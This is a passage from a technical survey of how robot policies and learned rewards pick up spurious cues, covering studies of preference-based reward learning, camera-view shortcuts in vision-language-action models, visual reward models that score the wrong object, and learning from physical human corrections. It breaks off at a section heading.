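Inspecting the agent's estimate of future reward would not necessarily have revealed the cue that drove its behaviour. In CoinRun, that estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials. The part of the network that chose actions had learned to go right, even though the part that estimated reward had learned to associate the wall with reward.

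### Rewards that predict preferences but produce bad behaviour

In CoinRun, the reward was correct, but the agent learned the wrong thing from it. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies cases where the reward itself has to be learned from judgements about which of two trajectories is better. The researchers knew the true reward. The misleading cues came from the robot's ordinary inputs and the way the researchers generated the trajectories, not from a correlation they had deliberately planted. Their experiments are therefore somewhat closer to ordinary data than those with the brake light or the coin, although all of them were run in simulation.

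In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food on a spoon to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, Tien and colleagues trained an expert on the true reward, then collected 40, 120 or 324 trajectories of uneven quality by making it act at random a set fraction of the time, from never to always. They compared every possible pair (780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons), preferring the trajectory with the higher true reward. They trained a neural network on these preferences to learn a reward, then trained a new policy for a million steps to maximise that learned reward.

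| Task | Comparisons | Accuracy on new pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 780 | 0.939 | 0.040 | 0.827 |
| Reacher | 7,140 | 0.962 | 0.053 | 0.827 |
| Reacher | 52,326 | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 780 | 0.891 | 0.057 | 0.990 |
| Feeding | 7,140 | 0.960 | 0.437 | 0.990 |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 780 | 0.869 | 0.000 | 0.970 |
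| Itch Scratching | 7,140 | 0.918 | 0.003 | 0.970 |
| Itch Scratching | 52,326 | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

The learned rewards predicted preferences well, but the robots trained on them mostly failed at their tasks. With the largest dataset in Reacher, the learned reward gave the failing policy an average score of 45.0 and the policy trained on the true reward only 3.4, so poor optimisation does not explain the failures. Tien and colleagues conclude that learning failed even as the data grew. That is fair for Reacher and Itch Scratching but too strong for Feeding, where success rose from about 6% to 60%. In another task, which involved making a simulated animal run, the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the inputs. The learned reward for that task was roughly right with 7,140 or more comparisons.

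The gap arises because the new pairs resemble the training pairs, whereas training pushes a policy towards whatever states the learned reward rates highest, including states that no trajectory reached. In Feeding, nearly all the trajectories approached the mouth from the front. Let d be the spoon's position, negative in front of the mouth, zero at the mouth and positive behind it. The true reward rises as |d| shrinks. A reward that simply rises with d ranks −10, −5 and 0 in the same order as the true reward, but it rates +10, behind the person's head, above 0, in the mouth. The robot moved its spoon towards the back of the head. In Reacher, faster-turning arms tended to have slightly higher rewards in the data, and the policy exploited this by spinning.

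A user who can say which concepts matter could help with the Reacher failure but not the Feeding one. Arm speed is irrelevant in Reacher, and removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved performance, almost in proportion to the number removed. Removing them brought no benefit in Feeding, because the spoon's position is relevant and the learned reward depended on it in the wrong way. Even if the user had correctly marked every relevant feature, the robot would still have reached behind her head. Leaving out a relevant feature also hurts performance. In a separate comparison, the robot succeeded 4% of the time when the reward's inputs omitted the food, compared with 97.3% when they included it. Without that input, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.

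Larger reward networks did not reliably help. Results improved steadily with network size only in Feeding with the largest dataset, and in Reacher the largest network did worse than the smallest. In one comparison, a larger network's reward was closer to the true reward on the training trajectories but further from it on the states the new policy visited.

Errors in the preferences made the resulting policy far worse. This happened with a simulated user who followed the noisily rational model with β = 1, even though accuracy on new pairs was at least as high as with a perfect user. Tien and colleagues counted the wrong labels in some runs and found that fewer than 3% of labels were wrong. Noise can in theory reveal how strongly someone prefers an option, but it was harmful here. In a preliminary test, the researchers also collected new comparisons from the latest policy over 50 rounds. These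 should have covered the states the policy was exploiting, but the problem remained.

### Cues that usually hold

When a misleading cue predicts the right behaviour nine times in ten, the training data still contains some counterexamples. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) studies this case in six small grid worlds, with a fixed set of recorded runs for the learner to compare. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. In runs where the agent walks to the goal and stops, calm water predicts success. If the learned reward assigns high value to calm water, the agent can maximise that reward by standing still anywhere, so the failure appears even when the scene is the same in training and testing. In the other three worlds, a feature of the goal is usually the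 same in training but varies in testing. For example, the key that the agent must pick up is usually yellow in training.

Their remedy, IMPEC, tracks uncertainty about the reward and picks the recorded run whose rank would reduce that uncertainty most. A few comparisons then place the run in an ordered list. The list implies further preferences, since A beats C if A beats B and B beats C. A full ranking of 30 runs without ties implies 435 pairwise preferences.

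IMPEC raised the average return in a world with lava and rippling water from 8.70 to 17.65, using the same number of questions as the ordinary method. The ordinary method's average combined runs that learned the goal with runs that learned the cue. In a separate test, 6 of 25 runs failed with the ordinary method and 2 of 25 failed with IMPEC, a difference that chance could plausibly produce (p = 0.082). The paper's text describes IMPEC's p-values as 0.1 or lower, but its full list gives 0.26 for the coloured keys and 0.37 for a task with doors. Only the p-value for a goal that changed position is below 0.05. The evidence that better-chosen comparisons help with the colour cue is therefore weak.

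The ordinary method still failed in some runs when it had six times as many comparisons as IMPEC started with. It became as consistent as IMPEC only with ten times as many, presumably because the larger samples included more exceptions to the cue.

A perfect colour cue is harder for a reward to ignore, particularly when the reward works from images. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) had a simulated arm handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking and pulling tasks and always blue in the pushing and placing tasks. They then swapped the colours. A reward trained for picking alone judged 83.3% of pairs correctly before the swap and 16.7% after it. The two figures add up to 100%, as they would if the reward relied only on colour and the swap reversed every judgement.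 Accuracy fell from 100% to 5.3% for pulling but only to 61.0% for pushing, so the effect of an equally perfect cue can vary greatly between tasks.

Training one reward on all four tasks, where the colours conflict, raised accuracy after the swap to 53.3% for picking and 58.7% for pulling. With the stricter version of the method, adding a reason to each preference ("the cube is larger") raised these accuracies to 96.0% and 98.0%. A program supplied the preferences and reasons, and its reasons were never wrong in this test, whereas a real user's would be less reliable.

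### Distractors in robot manipulation

An uneven dataset can also teach a physical robot a misleading cue. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. The demonstrations contained both motions equally often, but each appeared more often with one background colour. The test used a white background, which had been more common with horizontal pulls. A method called Cupid traced the failures to demonstrations of horizontal pulls against white, and rebalancing the dataset on that basis gave a success rate of 84%. Another method, Demo-SCORE, learned to distinguish failed runs from successful ones and attributed the failures to the stacked book, which the robot should have attended to. A method that looks for whatever accompanies failure can therefore be misled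 by correlations in the data, as the policy was.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, adapted the masks of de Haan and colleagues to a modern manipulation policy, the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), which predicts a sequence of actions at a time. In simulation, one robot arm had to pick up a red cube and pass it to another. Six other cubes stood on the table in every demonstration, and the researchers removed them for the test. Their version, Causal-ACT, trains with random masks over the image features and then uses 50 rewarded trial runs to choose a mask. Success rates without the six cubes were as follows:

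| Policy | Touched cube | Lifted cube | Passed it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Causal-ACT, chosen mask | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Causal-ACT, random mask | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Causal-ACT, nothing masked | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| ACT, one to six varied cubes | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Causal-ACT's success rate on the complete task was 0.82, compared with 0.23 for ACT. With the six cubes present, ACT's rate had been 0.89. The paper's text gives 0.88 for Causal-ACT on the complete task, but that is its rate for touching the cube.

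The six cubes were less clearly a misleading cue. Their colour and position never changed in training, so they could not have predicted which action to take. ACT may have used them as landmarks, or the empty table may have produced image features that were absent from training. ACT still touched the right cube in 87% of trials and mostly failed afterwards, which looks more like a problem with movement than with choosing the target.

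The random mask, which required no search, raised success from 0.23 to 0.48, about two fifths of the total gain, and did nearly as well at lifting as the mask selected by the search. Training with half the features hidden evidently makes a policy more robust, whichever half is hidden when the policy is used. The search added the rest of the gain, but it can hardly have identified the true causes, because 50 trial runs cannot settle the relevance of each of the mask's 153,600 entries. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also do not state whether the six cubes were present in those runs. If they were absent, the search selected the mask under the test conditions.

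With nothing masked, the policy succeeded only 2% of the time. Irrelevant information alone probably doesn't explain this, since plain ACT also receives every feature and succeeded 23% of the time. Random masks over 153,600 entries nearly always hide about half of them, so the network had practically no training with all of them visible. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest this as part of the explanation.

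Varying the distractors worked better than masking but required more varied demonstrations. The 0.91 in the last row comes from ACT trained with one to six extra cubes, each number equally likely, in changing colours and positions. When there were always six extra cubes, still in changing colours and positions, success on the empty table was only 0.34.

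## Tests of large robot policies for reliance on incidental cues

A policy that has only seen one table with six cubes on it may well come to rely on the cubes. Policies trained on far more varied data can also rely on incidental cues. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a public collection of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. Hardly any colour, table or camera position stays the same throughout OXE. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, all three policies went to pick up a can of Coke instead. Both tasks occur in OXE, but the can appears in only one laboratory's recordings and the spoon task in another's. Xing and colleagues call such reliance on spurious cues shortcut learning.

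### Many narrow datasets in one collection

The laboratories behind OXE made their recordings separately. Cameras and furniture are awkward to move between recordings, and most of the sub-datasets contain fewer than ten tasks. To measure how varied each one is, Xing and colleagues took the first image of every recording and used two pretrained vision networks to turn it into a vector of length 1. They then computed

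diversity = 1 / average of exp(−t‖u − v‖²)

where the average runs over pairs of image vectors u and v, and t sets how close two images must be to count as similar. A sub-dataset of identical images scores 1. With t = 20, the value they used for their main comparison, the score is about 7 if every pair is a squared distance of 0.1 apart, and about 22,000 if the distance is 0.5. OXE's sub-datasets scored far below ordinary image collections such as ImageNet. Even DROID, a newer robot dataset that its makers designed for variety, fell short by several orders of magnitude, although the exponential makes such gaps look larger than the underlying distances.

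Taking u from one sub-dataset and v from another measures the disparity between them. Most OXE images show an indoor tabletop, so images from different sub-datasets were never very far apart, but they were rarely close either. Of the 182,158 tasks in OXE, only 165 appear in more than one sub-dataset. A policy can therefore often use the background to identify the sub-dataset and narrow the task to the few it contains.

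Xing and colleagues express this risk as the information that an irrelevant factor v, such as the camera view, carries about a relevant factor u, such as the instruction. They scale it so that 1 means each determines the other. For two equally large sub-datasets with no tasks or views in common, it equals

4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropies, in bits, of the tasks and views within each sub-dataset. With one task and one view in each, C is 0 and the result is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common views in each, C is 8 and the result is 1/3. The view still identifies the sub-dataset with certainty in the second case, but it no longer settles which of the four tasks to do, so the policy has a reason to use the instruction.

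A second formula is meant to show that overlap between the sub-datasets also weakens the shortcut. It is wrong as stated, because it counts a task or view as shared even if one sub-dataset almost never contains it. Suppose both laboratories film a spoon and a can from the left and from the right. The first films the spoon 99% of the time and uses the left camera 99% of the time, while the second films the can 99% of the time and uses the right camera 99% of the time. The formula gives zero for the scaled information, but the true value is about 0.86. The proof works if each shared task and view is equally common in both sub-datasets, and a few recordings of the other laboratory's task would not meet that condition.

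### What happened when the camera moved

To test these ideas, Xing and colleagues planted a cue in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. The robot had to put a bowl on a plate. In the training data, one range of camera angles always accompanied one set of starting positions for the bowl, and a second range accompanied another set. The researchers then swapped the ranges and tested a policy that uses only images, a small VLA called MiniVLA, and π0, a large VLA already trained on many robot datasets. When each half of the data was narrow and the halves were far apart, all three failed completely at the swapped views and acted as if the bowl were where that view had usually shown it. Widening the range of views within each half, or bringing the halves closer together, first reduced this behaviour and then produced some successes.

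More variety can also make the problem worse. MiniVLA's success at the swapped views fell to zero when the number of camera views was raised from two to ten but each task was given its own view. Some of OXE has this structure. In one sub-dataset, the background changed as people moved around the laboratory, and the tasks changed at the same times.

On a physical arm, π0 learned from 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, filmed by a camera on the left, and 20 of putting a snack bag on the plate, filmed by a camera on the right. Both bags were always on the table. The cameras were then swapped for testing, and human judges scored each run 1 if the robot went for the wrong bag, 0.5 if its choice was unclear and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction.

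| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success, cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Plus a third object, filmed by both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| Plus generated images from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The repair with the third object is more surprising, because the policy still had no demonstration of the tissue-bag task from the right or of the snack-bag task from the left. The new recordings showed only that the view need not determine the task, and this carried over to the other two objects. In a similar experiment with fruit, where the background was also a cue, the researchers cut each object out of its images and pasted it into the other scene. The shortcut score fell from 0.8 to 0.25 on the physical robot, but only from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation. These tests were small, with ten trials per condition, and Xing and colleagues did not try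 the repairs on a dataset as large as OXE or identify which cues policies trained on all of OXE rely on.

They take some encouragement from π0.5, a successor to π0 whose developers largely avoided OXE in favour of more carefully controlled data. But in a later test, this pretraining did not stop π0.5 from relying on camera view to choose its task. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, fine-tuned it on two LIBERO tasks, each with its own camera view. When the views were swapped, π0.5 attempted the wrong task every time. This matters for household robots because an owner's demonstrations are likely to be few and to come from one kitchen.

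General-purpose models that need no such fine-tuning may avoid this problem. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated arm by naming target positions for the gripper. Before receiving any corrections, it put a mug into a microwave in 94.8% of trials, even though the trials changed the camera view or the robot's starting position. The researchers had picked the task because π0.5 did badly on it. The test included no cue that competed with the instruction, so it shows that the model can tolerate a new view, but not that it would resist a shortcut.

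### Making the instruction easier to use than the scene

Gerigk and colleagues found that the training data alone did not determine how strongly a policy relied on the camera. SmolVLA, a much smaller model than π0, never attempted the wrong task in their test. When they replaced its vision-language network with the one from π0, it became very prone to doing so. To see where the cue took hold, they compared the policy's internal state h, just before it chose an action, with its average state on each of the two training tasks:

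margin = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

Here c_task is the average for the task in the instruction, and c_cue is the average for the task that the camera view suggests. A positive margin means the state is closer to the wrong task. Across 21 combinations of model and camera angle, the margin correlated strongly with how often the robot attempted the wrong task (rank correlation 0.83). Blocking one input at a time showed that images moved the state towards the wrong task in the early layers. In SmolVLA, the instruction moved it back towards the instructed task in later layers, but in π0 this correction was weak.

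Their remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that tries to guess the task from the image features alone. Training improves the classifier but reverses its gradient when it reaches the visual part of the policy, so the visual features keep shifting in ways that make the guess harder. The instruction stays the same throughout, which makes it the steadier guide to the task. The images do not lose the information, since a fresh classifier could still recover the task from them after training. In LIBERO, with the largest difference between camera views, the percentages were:

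| Policy | Attempted the wrong task, before → after | Success at swapped views | Success at familiar views |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 99 → 0 | 0 → 48 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 100 → 28 | 0 → 28 | 66 → 45 |
| MiniVLA | 100 → 0 | 0 → 26 | 50 → 44 |
| SmolVLA | 0 → 0 | 10 → 73 | 62 → 74 |

Scrubbing worked in two of the π0.5 training runs, but in the third the robot still attempted the wrong task about 90% of the time, a difference the average does not show. SmolVLA had no shortcut to remove, so its improvement must have another cause. SmolVLA's visual network is normally frozen, so scrubbing required a trainable adapter, which may account for some of the gain.

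Tests on a physical robot included a cue closer to the mug example. In training, a green cup always went to the right and a purple cup to the left. When the colours were swapped, a variant of SmolVLA attempted the wrong side in 17.5% of trials. Adding a blue towel behind the purple cup in training raised this to 100%, which suggests that the cup's colour alone was a fairly weak cue. Scrubbing reduced both figures to zero. Each figure comes from a single trained policy.

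Users of the method have to choose how strongly to scrub. Gerigk and colleagues chose the strength for each model partly by its success on the swapped combinations. That test requires already knowing the cue, and they describe choosing the strength without such a test as an open problem. They also tried only pairs of tasks. A more basic difficulty is that, after scrubbing, the robot has to get from the instruction what it used to get from the scene. Both owners of the glass mug say "get my mug", so relying more on the instruction would not help the robot tell which owner it is serving.

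### Separating the task from its appearance

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, take a different approach, which they abbreviate to DILL. They first train two video encoders, networks that compress a clip into a vector. The task encoder learns to give similar vectors to one clip under two different alterations, such as a new camera angle and a new background. The domain encoder learns to give similar vectors to two different clips under the same alteration. Both minimise a contrastive loss,

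−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s_k/τ) ]

where s⁺ is the similarity of the matching pair, the sum runs over every candidate in the batch, and τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes them. A further penalty discourages the two encoders from carrying the same information.

The policy then learns to use the current image and the instruction to predict the task vector of the next frames. It also forms a summary of the present that training pushes away from the domain vector. The part of the network that selects actions receives only the prediction and the summary. The robot doesn't need the two encoders after training.

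On the LIBERO test with swapped cameras, an ordinary VLA of the same design never succeeded and had a shortcut score of 0.73, while DILL succeeded in 58% of trials and scored 0.05. Giving the ordinary VLA the same altered recordings barely helped (2% success and a score of 0.69), so the benefit came from how DILL used them. Without its lookahead, DILL still succeeded in 62% of swapped trials and scored 0.03, but its success at familiar views fell from 66% to 50%.

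On LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that alters the LIBERO tasks, DILL averaged 69.1% over four kinds of visual change, 11.4 points more than OpenVLA-OFT, the best existing policy in the comparison.

| Policy | Camera | Lighting | Background | Sensor noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 10.4 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 49.9 | 57.7 |
| Ordinary VLA, same altered recordings | 39.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 6.3 | 38.2 |
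| DILL | 68.4 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 68.7 | 69.1 |

DILL's lead comes entirely from the camera and noise tests. It did worse than OpenVLA-OFT under new lighting and much worse against new backgrounds, partly because it was also less successful on the unaltered tasks (81.6% compared with 95.3%). It had not trained on any images from LIBERO-Plus, but its encoders had learned from alterations of all four kinds. With reworded instructions, DILL succeeded in only 2.9% of trials. A plain average over the benchmark's seven categories gives DILL 50.8% and OpenVLA-OFT 58.5%. (The paper compares DILL's 50.8% with OpenVLA-OFT's official benchmark total of 55.8%.) DILL is therefore good at ignoring camera changes, but the benchmark does not show that it is more robust overall.

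In tests on a physical robot, the training data showed red targets only from the left and blue targets only from the right. When these pairings were swapped, DILL carried out the instruction 80.2% of the time, compared with 29.7% for the ordinary policy. In three other tasks, DILL also handled moving backgrounds and cast shadows better, though neither appeared in its encoders' training data.

### When copying an input is part of the exact solution

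*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes a shortcut that better data cannot remove, because the shortcut does not depend on the data. A large policy stays fixed while a small network learns to correct it from an operator who takes over when the robot goes wrong. The small network has to predict a_h − a_b, the difference between the operator's action a_h and the action a_b that the large policy proposes.

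It seems natural to show the small network a_b. But any correction Δ also defines a complete policy, f = a_b + Δ, and

Δ − (a_h − a_b) = f − a_h

so the two have exactly the same errors. Fitting the correction is then the same problem as copying everything the operator does. The network can get the −a_b part by copying its input with the sign reversed, which cancels the large policy's contribution. It must then learn the operator's full action from a handful of takeovers, in the very situations that defeated the larger model. Collecting more takeovers does not discourage the copying, because the copy is part of the correct answer.

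The proposed fix is to withhold a_b and reveal only the size of the planned movement. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the large policy alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. The fix raised this to 95.0%, while a version that also received a_b reached 40.0%. On a physical arm, two hours of corrections raised success at plugging in connectors from 10.0% to 53.3%, while retraining the large policy with the same amount of human effort reached 20.0%.

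The theorem does not fully explain why withholding a_b works. The large policy computes a_b from the images and the robot's state, so a network flexible enough to represent any function of those could reconstruct a_b and cancel it. Withholding a_b probably works because this is hard for a small network to learn. The case also differs from the mug example, since the copied input is not a visual cue and the target does depend on it. In both, though, the designer's choice of inputs and targets can create a dependence that no number of demonstrations will remove.

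### Rewards that score the wrong object

A robot can also learn from a visual reward model, a network that scores a video of the robot on how well the robot carried out an instruction. These models train on much the same recordings as the policies. For example, RoboReward is an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model fine-tuned on OXE, according to *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026).

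In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether objects mislead such rewards. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. They fine-tuned its policy to maximise the score from a reward model called Robometer, in five separate runs. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the share of trials in which the robot failed and opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Another reward model, RoboReward, produced the same pattern. The reward models were responsible, because when the policy trained on the simulator's own record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error.

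The usual accuracy check does not reveal the fault. Robometer scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time, close to chance, when the failure was a wrong-drawer one. The overall figure stays high because most failures are aimless and easy to recognise.

Training with a penalty for moving away from the original policy changes the probability of each outcome according to

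new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose successes and wrong-drawer failures both score 0.7, other failures score 0.2, and λ is 0.5. Starting from rates of 17%, 14% and 69%, the new rates are 30%, 25% and 45%. Opening the wrong drawer becomes more common even though it never outscores opening the right one, because both replace the aimless failures. Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict which of three layouts in a block-stacking task would cause trouble. Training raised wrong-block stacks from 20% to 69% in that layout and in neither of the others. When they ran the drawer policies on a physical arm, training on Robometer had increased wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%.

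Evidence about backgrounds and lighting is weaker. In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered videos of successful simulated runs without changing what the robot did. Heavy lighting changes shifted the scores of three existing reward models by 30 to 50%, and a moved camera shifted them by 43 to 60%. The scores of their own model shifted less, by 19% and 24%. These shifts may not change what a robot learns, though, if the scores of good and bad runs shift together. General-purpose models can also make wrong-object errors. In an example from *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 rated a task as fully complete even though the robot had dropped a product into the wrong basket.

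Luo and colleagues fix this by redrawing each video so that every object not named in the instruction stays in its starting place, then scoring the video again. If the robot opens the upper drawer when told to open a different one, the redrawn video shows the upper drawer closed, and the robot gets no reward. This removed the increase in wrong-drawer failures in simulation and on the physical arm. But if the robot knocked over a vase while opening the correct drawer, the redrawn video would show the vase upright, so the score would not reflect the accident.

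### The designer's choice of what to ignore

Each of these visual remedies requires someone to decide in advance which differences don't matter. Luo and colleagues exclude the movement of any object the instruction doesn't mention. Xing and colleagues class viewpoint, background and texture as irrelevant. DILL alters an image's view, background, lighting and colours, and trains the task encoder to treat the results as the same. The robot could still tell a red target from a blue one when the instruction named the colour, so the training doesn't erase colour altogether. Deciding in advance becomes a problem when the user has preferences they haven't stated.

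Adding an object's material to the list of irrelevant changes would suit the first owner of the glass mug but not the second, and a benchmark that treated material as irrelevant would count the second robot's mistake as a success. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a background may be a spurious cue in one setting and part of the task in another, and they suggest that future methods adapt to the context. But context cannot distinguish between two owners who give the same order in the same kitchen. The robot would still need evidence from its owner, who could, for example, approve each concept before anyone uses it to alter the training data.

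## Scripted corrections to the robot's motion and to the scene

An owner who sees the robot carrying her coffee over a laptop can push the arm aside without having to name a concept. Robot controllers usually treat such a push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way and returns to its planned path when she lets go. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues instead treat the push as evidence about the reward.

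Researchers who study such corrections usually decide in advance what each correction is meant to teach the robot. They simulate the person, make the corrections themselves, or show participants the path the robot should follow. They can then check whether the robot learned the intended concept, but they learn less about how people would correct a robot for their own reasons.

### From a push to a change in the reward

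A push moves the arm at one moment, whereas a reward scores a whole trajectory. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore start by estimating the trajectory the person had in mind. They take the robot's planned trajectory ξ_R, shift it at the point of the push, and let the shift fade smoothly along the path on either side. The result is the corrected trajectory ξ_H. They assume that the person chose it according to the noisily rational model, with a penalty for effort:

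P(ξ_H) ∝ exp(ω · Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

The effort penalty doesn't depend on the weights ω, so it drops out when the robot estimates them. After an approximation for the denominator, and with a prior that keeps the new weights close to the old ones, the most probable weights are those that maximise

ω · (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)) − ‖ω − ω_old‖² / (2α)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the update:

ω_new = ω_old + α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

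Each weight changes by the change in its feature multiplied by a learning rate α. The robot then replans the rest of the task with the new weights. Learning stops when the person is satisfied and stops pushing.

Suppose a robot initially cares only about keeping its path short, and someone pushes it away from a laptop. The push also lifts the arm a little and lengthens the path. With each feature scaled from 0 to 1 and α = 1, the update looks like this:

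| Feature | Planned path | Corrected path | Change | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from laptop | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Height above table | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Path length | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 | −1 | −0.9 |

The robot has learned to avoid the laptop, but also to carry the cup high and to penalize long paths slightly less, neither of which the person asked for. If she puts the laptop away, raising the cup by 0.3 while lengthening the path by 0.05 still increases the learned reward by 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.015, so the robot will lift her coffee over an empty table. She may not notice the mistake until then. As with the red mug on the right, the data are not enough to determine which of the features she meant.

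Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a seven-jointed arm that carried a cup. The arm tilted the cup, held it too high or took it over a laptop, and participants had to correct it by pushing it. The learning arm required significantly less force and time than an arm that resumed its old path after each push, and it followed the desired path more closely. Participants rated the learning arm's understanding of the task at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the other arm, but did not find it more predictable. In each task the robot considered only its speed and the one feature that needed correcting. There was no irrelevant feature for a push to change by accident, so the study could not reveal the problem in the table.

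### Updating one feature at a time

In 2018, the same researchers proposed updating only the weight of the feature that a push changes most. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) explain the reasoning in *Physical Interaction as Communication*. If a person wants to change one weight, her ideal push would alter the robot's path the same way a small change in that weight would. Computing this for every feature takes too long while someone is holding the arm, so the rule assumes that changing a weight mainly affects its own feature. The feature that changes most is then the most likely target.

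In the laptop example, the new weights would be 0.4, 0 and −1, and the robot would learn nothing about height. But if the push had raised the arm by 0.5, the rule would have put all the weight on height and none on the laptop. The comparison also requires features on a common scale, because a change of 10 centimetres cannot otherwise be ranked against a change of 10 degrees.

Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules, updating every weight and updating only one, in simulation. The simulated person wanted a cup carried closer to the table and didn't care how close it came to her body. When her corrections were perfect, the two rules performed identically. When she tended to pull the cup towards herself by accident, she had to correct the robot at 5.24 time steps on average if it updated every weight, and at 3.56 if it updated one. She spent much of the extra effort undoing what she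 had taught it by mistake.

Twelve people then corrected a physical arm. In one task, only the cup's height above the table was wrong, and in the other, its angle was wrong too. The single-feature rule produced fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks, and participants felt that they had less to undo. When both features needed correcting, it also led to more accurate final weights. When only height was wrong, the rule better preserved the cup's correct angle, but the robot ended up with a significantly less accurate height.

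Oddly, the rule that assumes a single intended change helped most when people had two things to change. Losey and colleagues suggest that isolating one feature becomes more useful as the teaching gets harder. The rule had no significant effect on the force people used or the time they spent, so its advantage lay in what the robot had learned by the end. Participants knew which rule the robot was using, which may have influenced how they pushed and how they rated it.

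### Checking whether any known feature explains the push

Both rules assume that the robot already has a feature for whatever the person cares about. Suppose she pushes the arm away from her body, but the robot has no feature for the arm's distance from people. If the push also lowers the arm, the robot will infer that she wants the cup closer to the table. Updating one feature at a time won't prevent this error.

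Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, use the person's effort to detect such cases. If she had wanted a lower cup, she would have pushed straight down. A hard sideways push that happens to lower the cup is a wasteful way to achieve that, so she probably wanted something else. The robot calculates the smallest push u\* that would have caused the same changes in its known features and compares it with the actual push u:

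β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here k is the number of joint forces, which is 7 for their arm, and β is the coefficient of the noisily rational model. If the squared size of the push is 10 and the smallest sufficient push has a squared size of 9, β is 3.5. If the smallest sufficient push instead has a squared size of 2, β is about 0.44. The person may have pushed deliberately in both cases, with the second push appearing more random only because the robot lacks the feature she had in mind.

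To interpret these values, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes from 12 people who had been told what to correct. They calculated β with and without the relevant feature in the robot's list, and used the results to convert any new β into a probability that a known feature explains the push. The robot makes the usual update in full when that probability is near 1 and hardly updates when it is near 0.

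In a study with 12 participants, the check significantly reduced errors when the robot lacked the feature that people were correcting. It made no significant difference when the robot had the feature, so it did not measurably slow useful learning. Participants reported less unintended learning but did not rate the robot as better at completing the task. This is unsurprising, since a robot that ignores a correction it can't explain still doesn't do what the person wanted.

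A wrong feature can also pass the check. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues extended the idea to complete demonstrations in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). They asked 12 people to move a cup while keeping it away from their bodies. The robot had features for efficiency, the table and a laptop, but not for people. From one starting position, none of these features explained the demonstrations, and the robot's confidence was correctly low. From another, some people's paths also stayed clear of the laptop. Given one of those paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was trying to avoid the laptop.

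The laptop was a spurious cue, but the check missed it because the cue explained the behaviour well. Other participants ignored the laptop, and combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence. As with the swapped mugs, revealing the problem required behaviour that fit one explanation but not the other. Bobu and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for robots that can represent more kinds of reward, because some wrong reward will nearly always fit a single correction.

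The check can also fail in the other direction. When participants were asked to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The robot's feature added up the distance to the table over the whole path, so the best path by that measure dropped to the table at once. These sensible demonstrations therefore looked noisy, and a single one often left the robot's estimate of what the person wanted uncertain, even though its list included the right feature.

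### Teaching a missing feature

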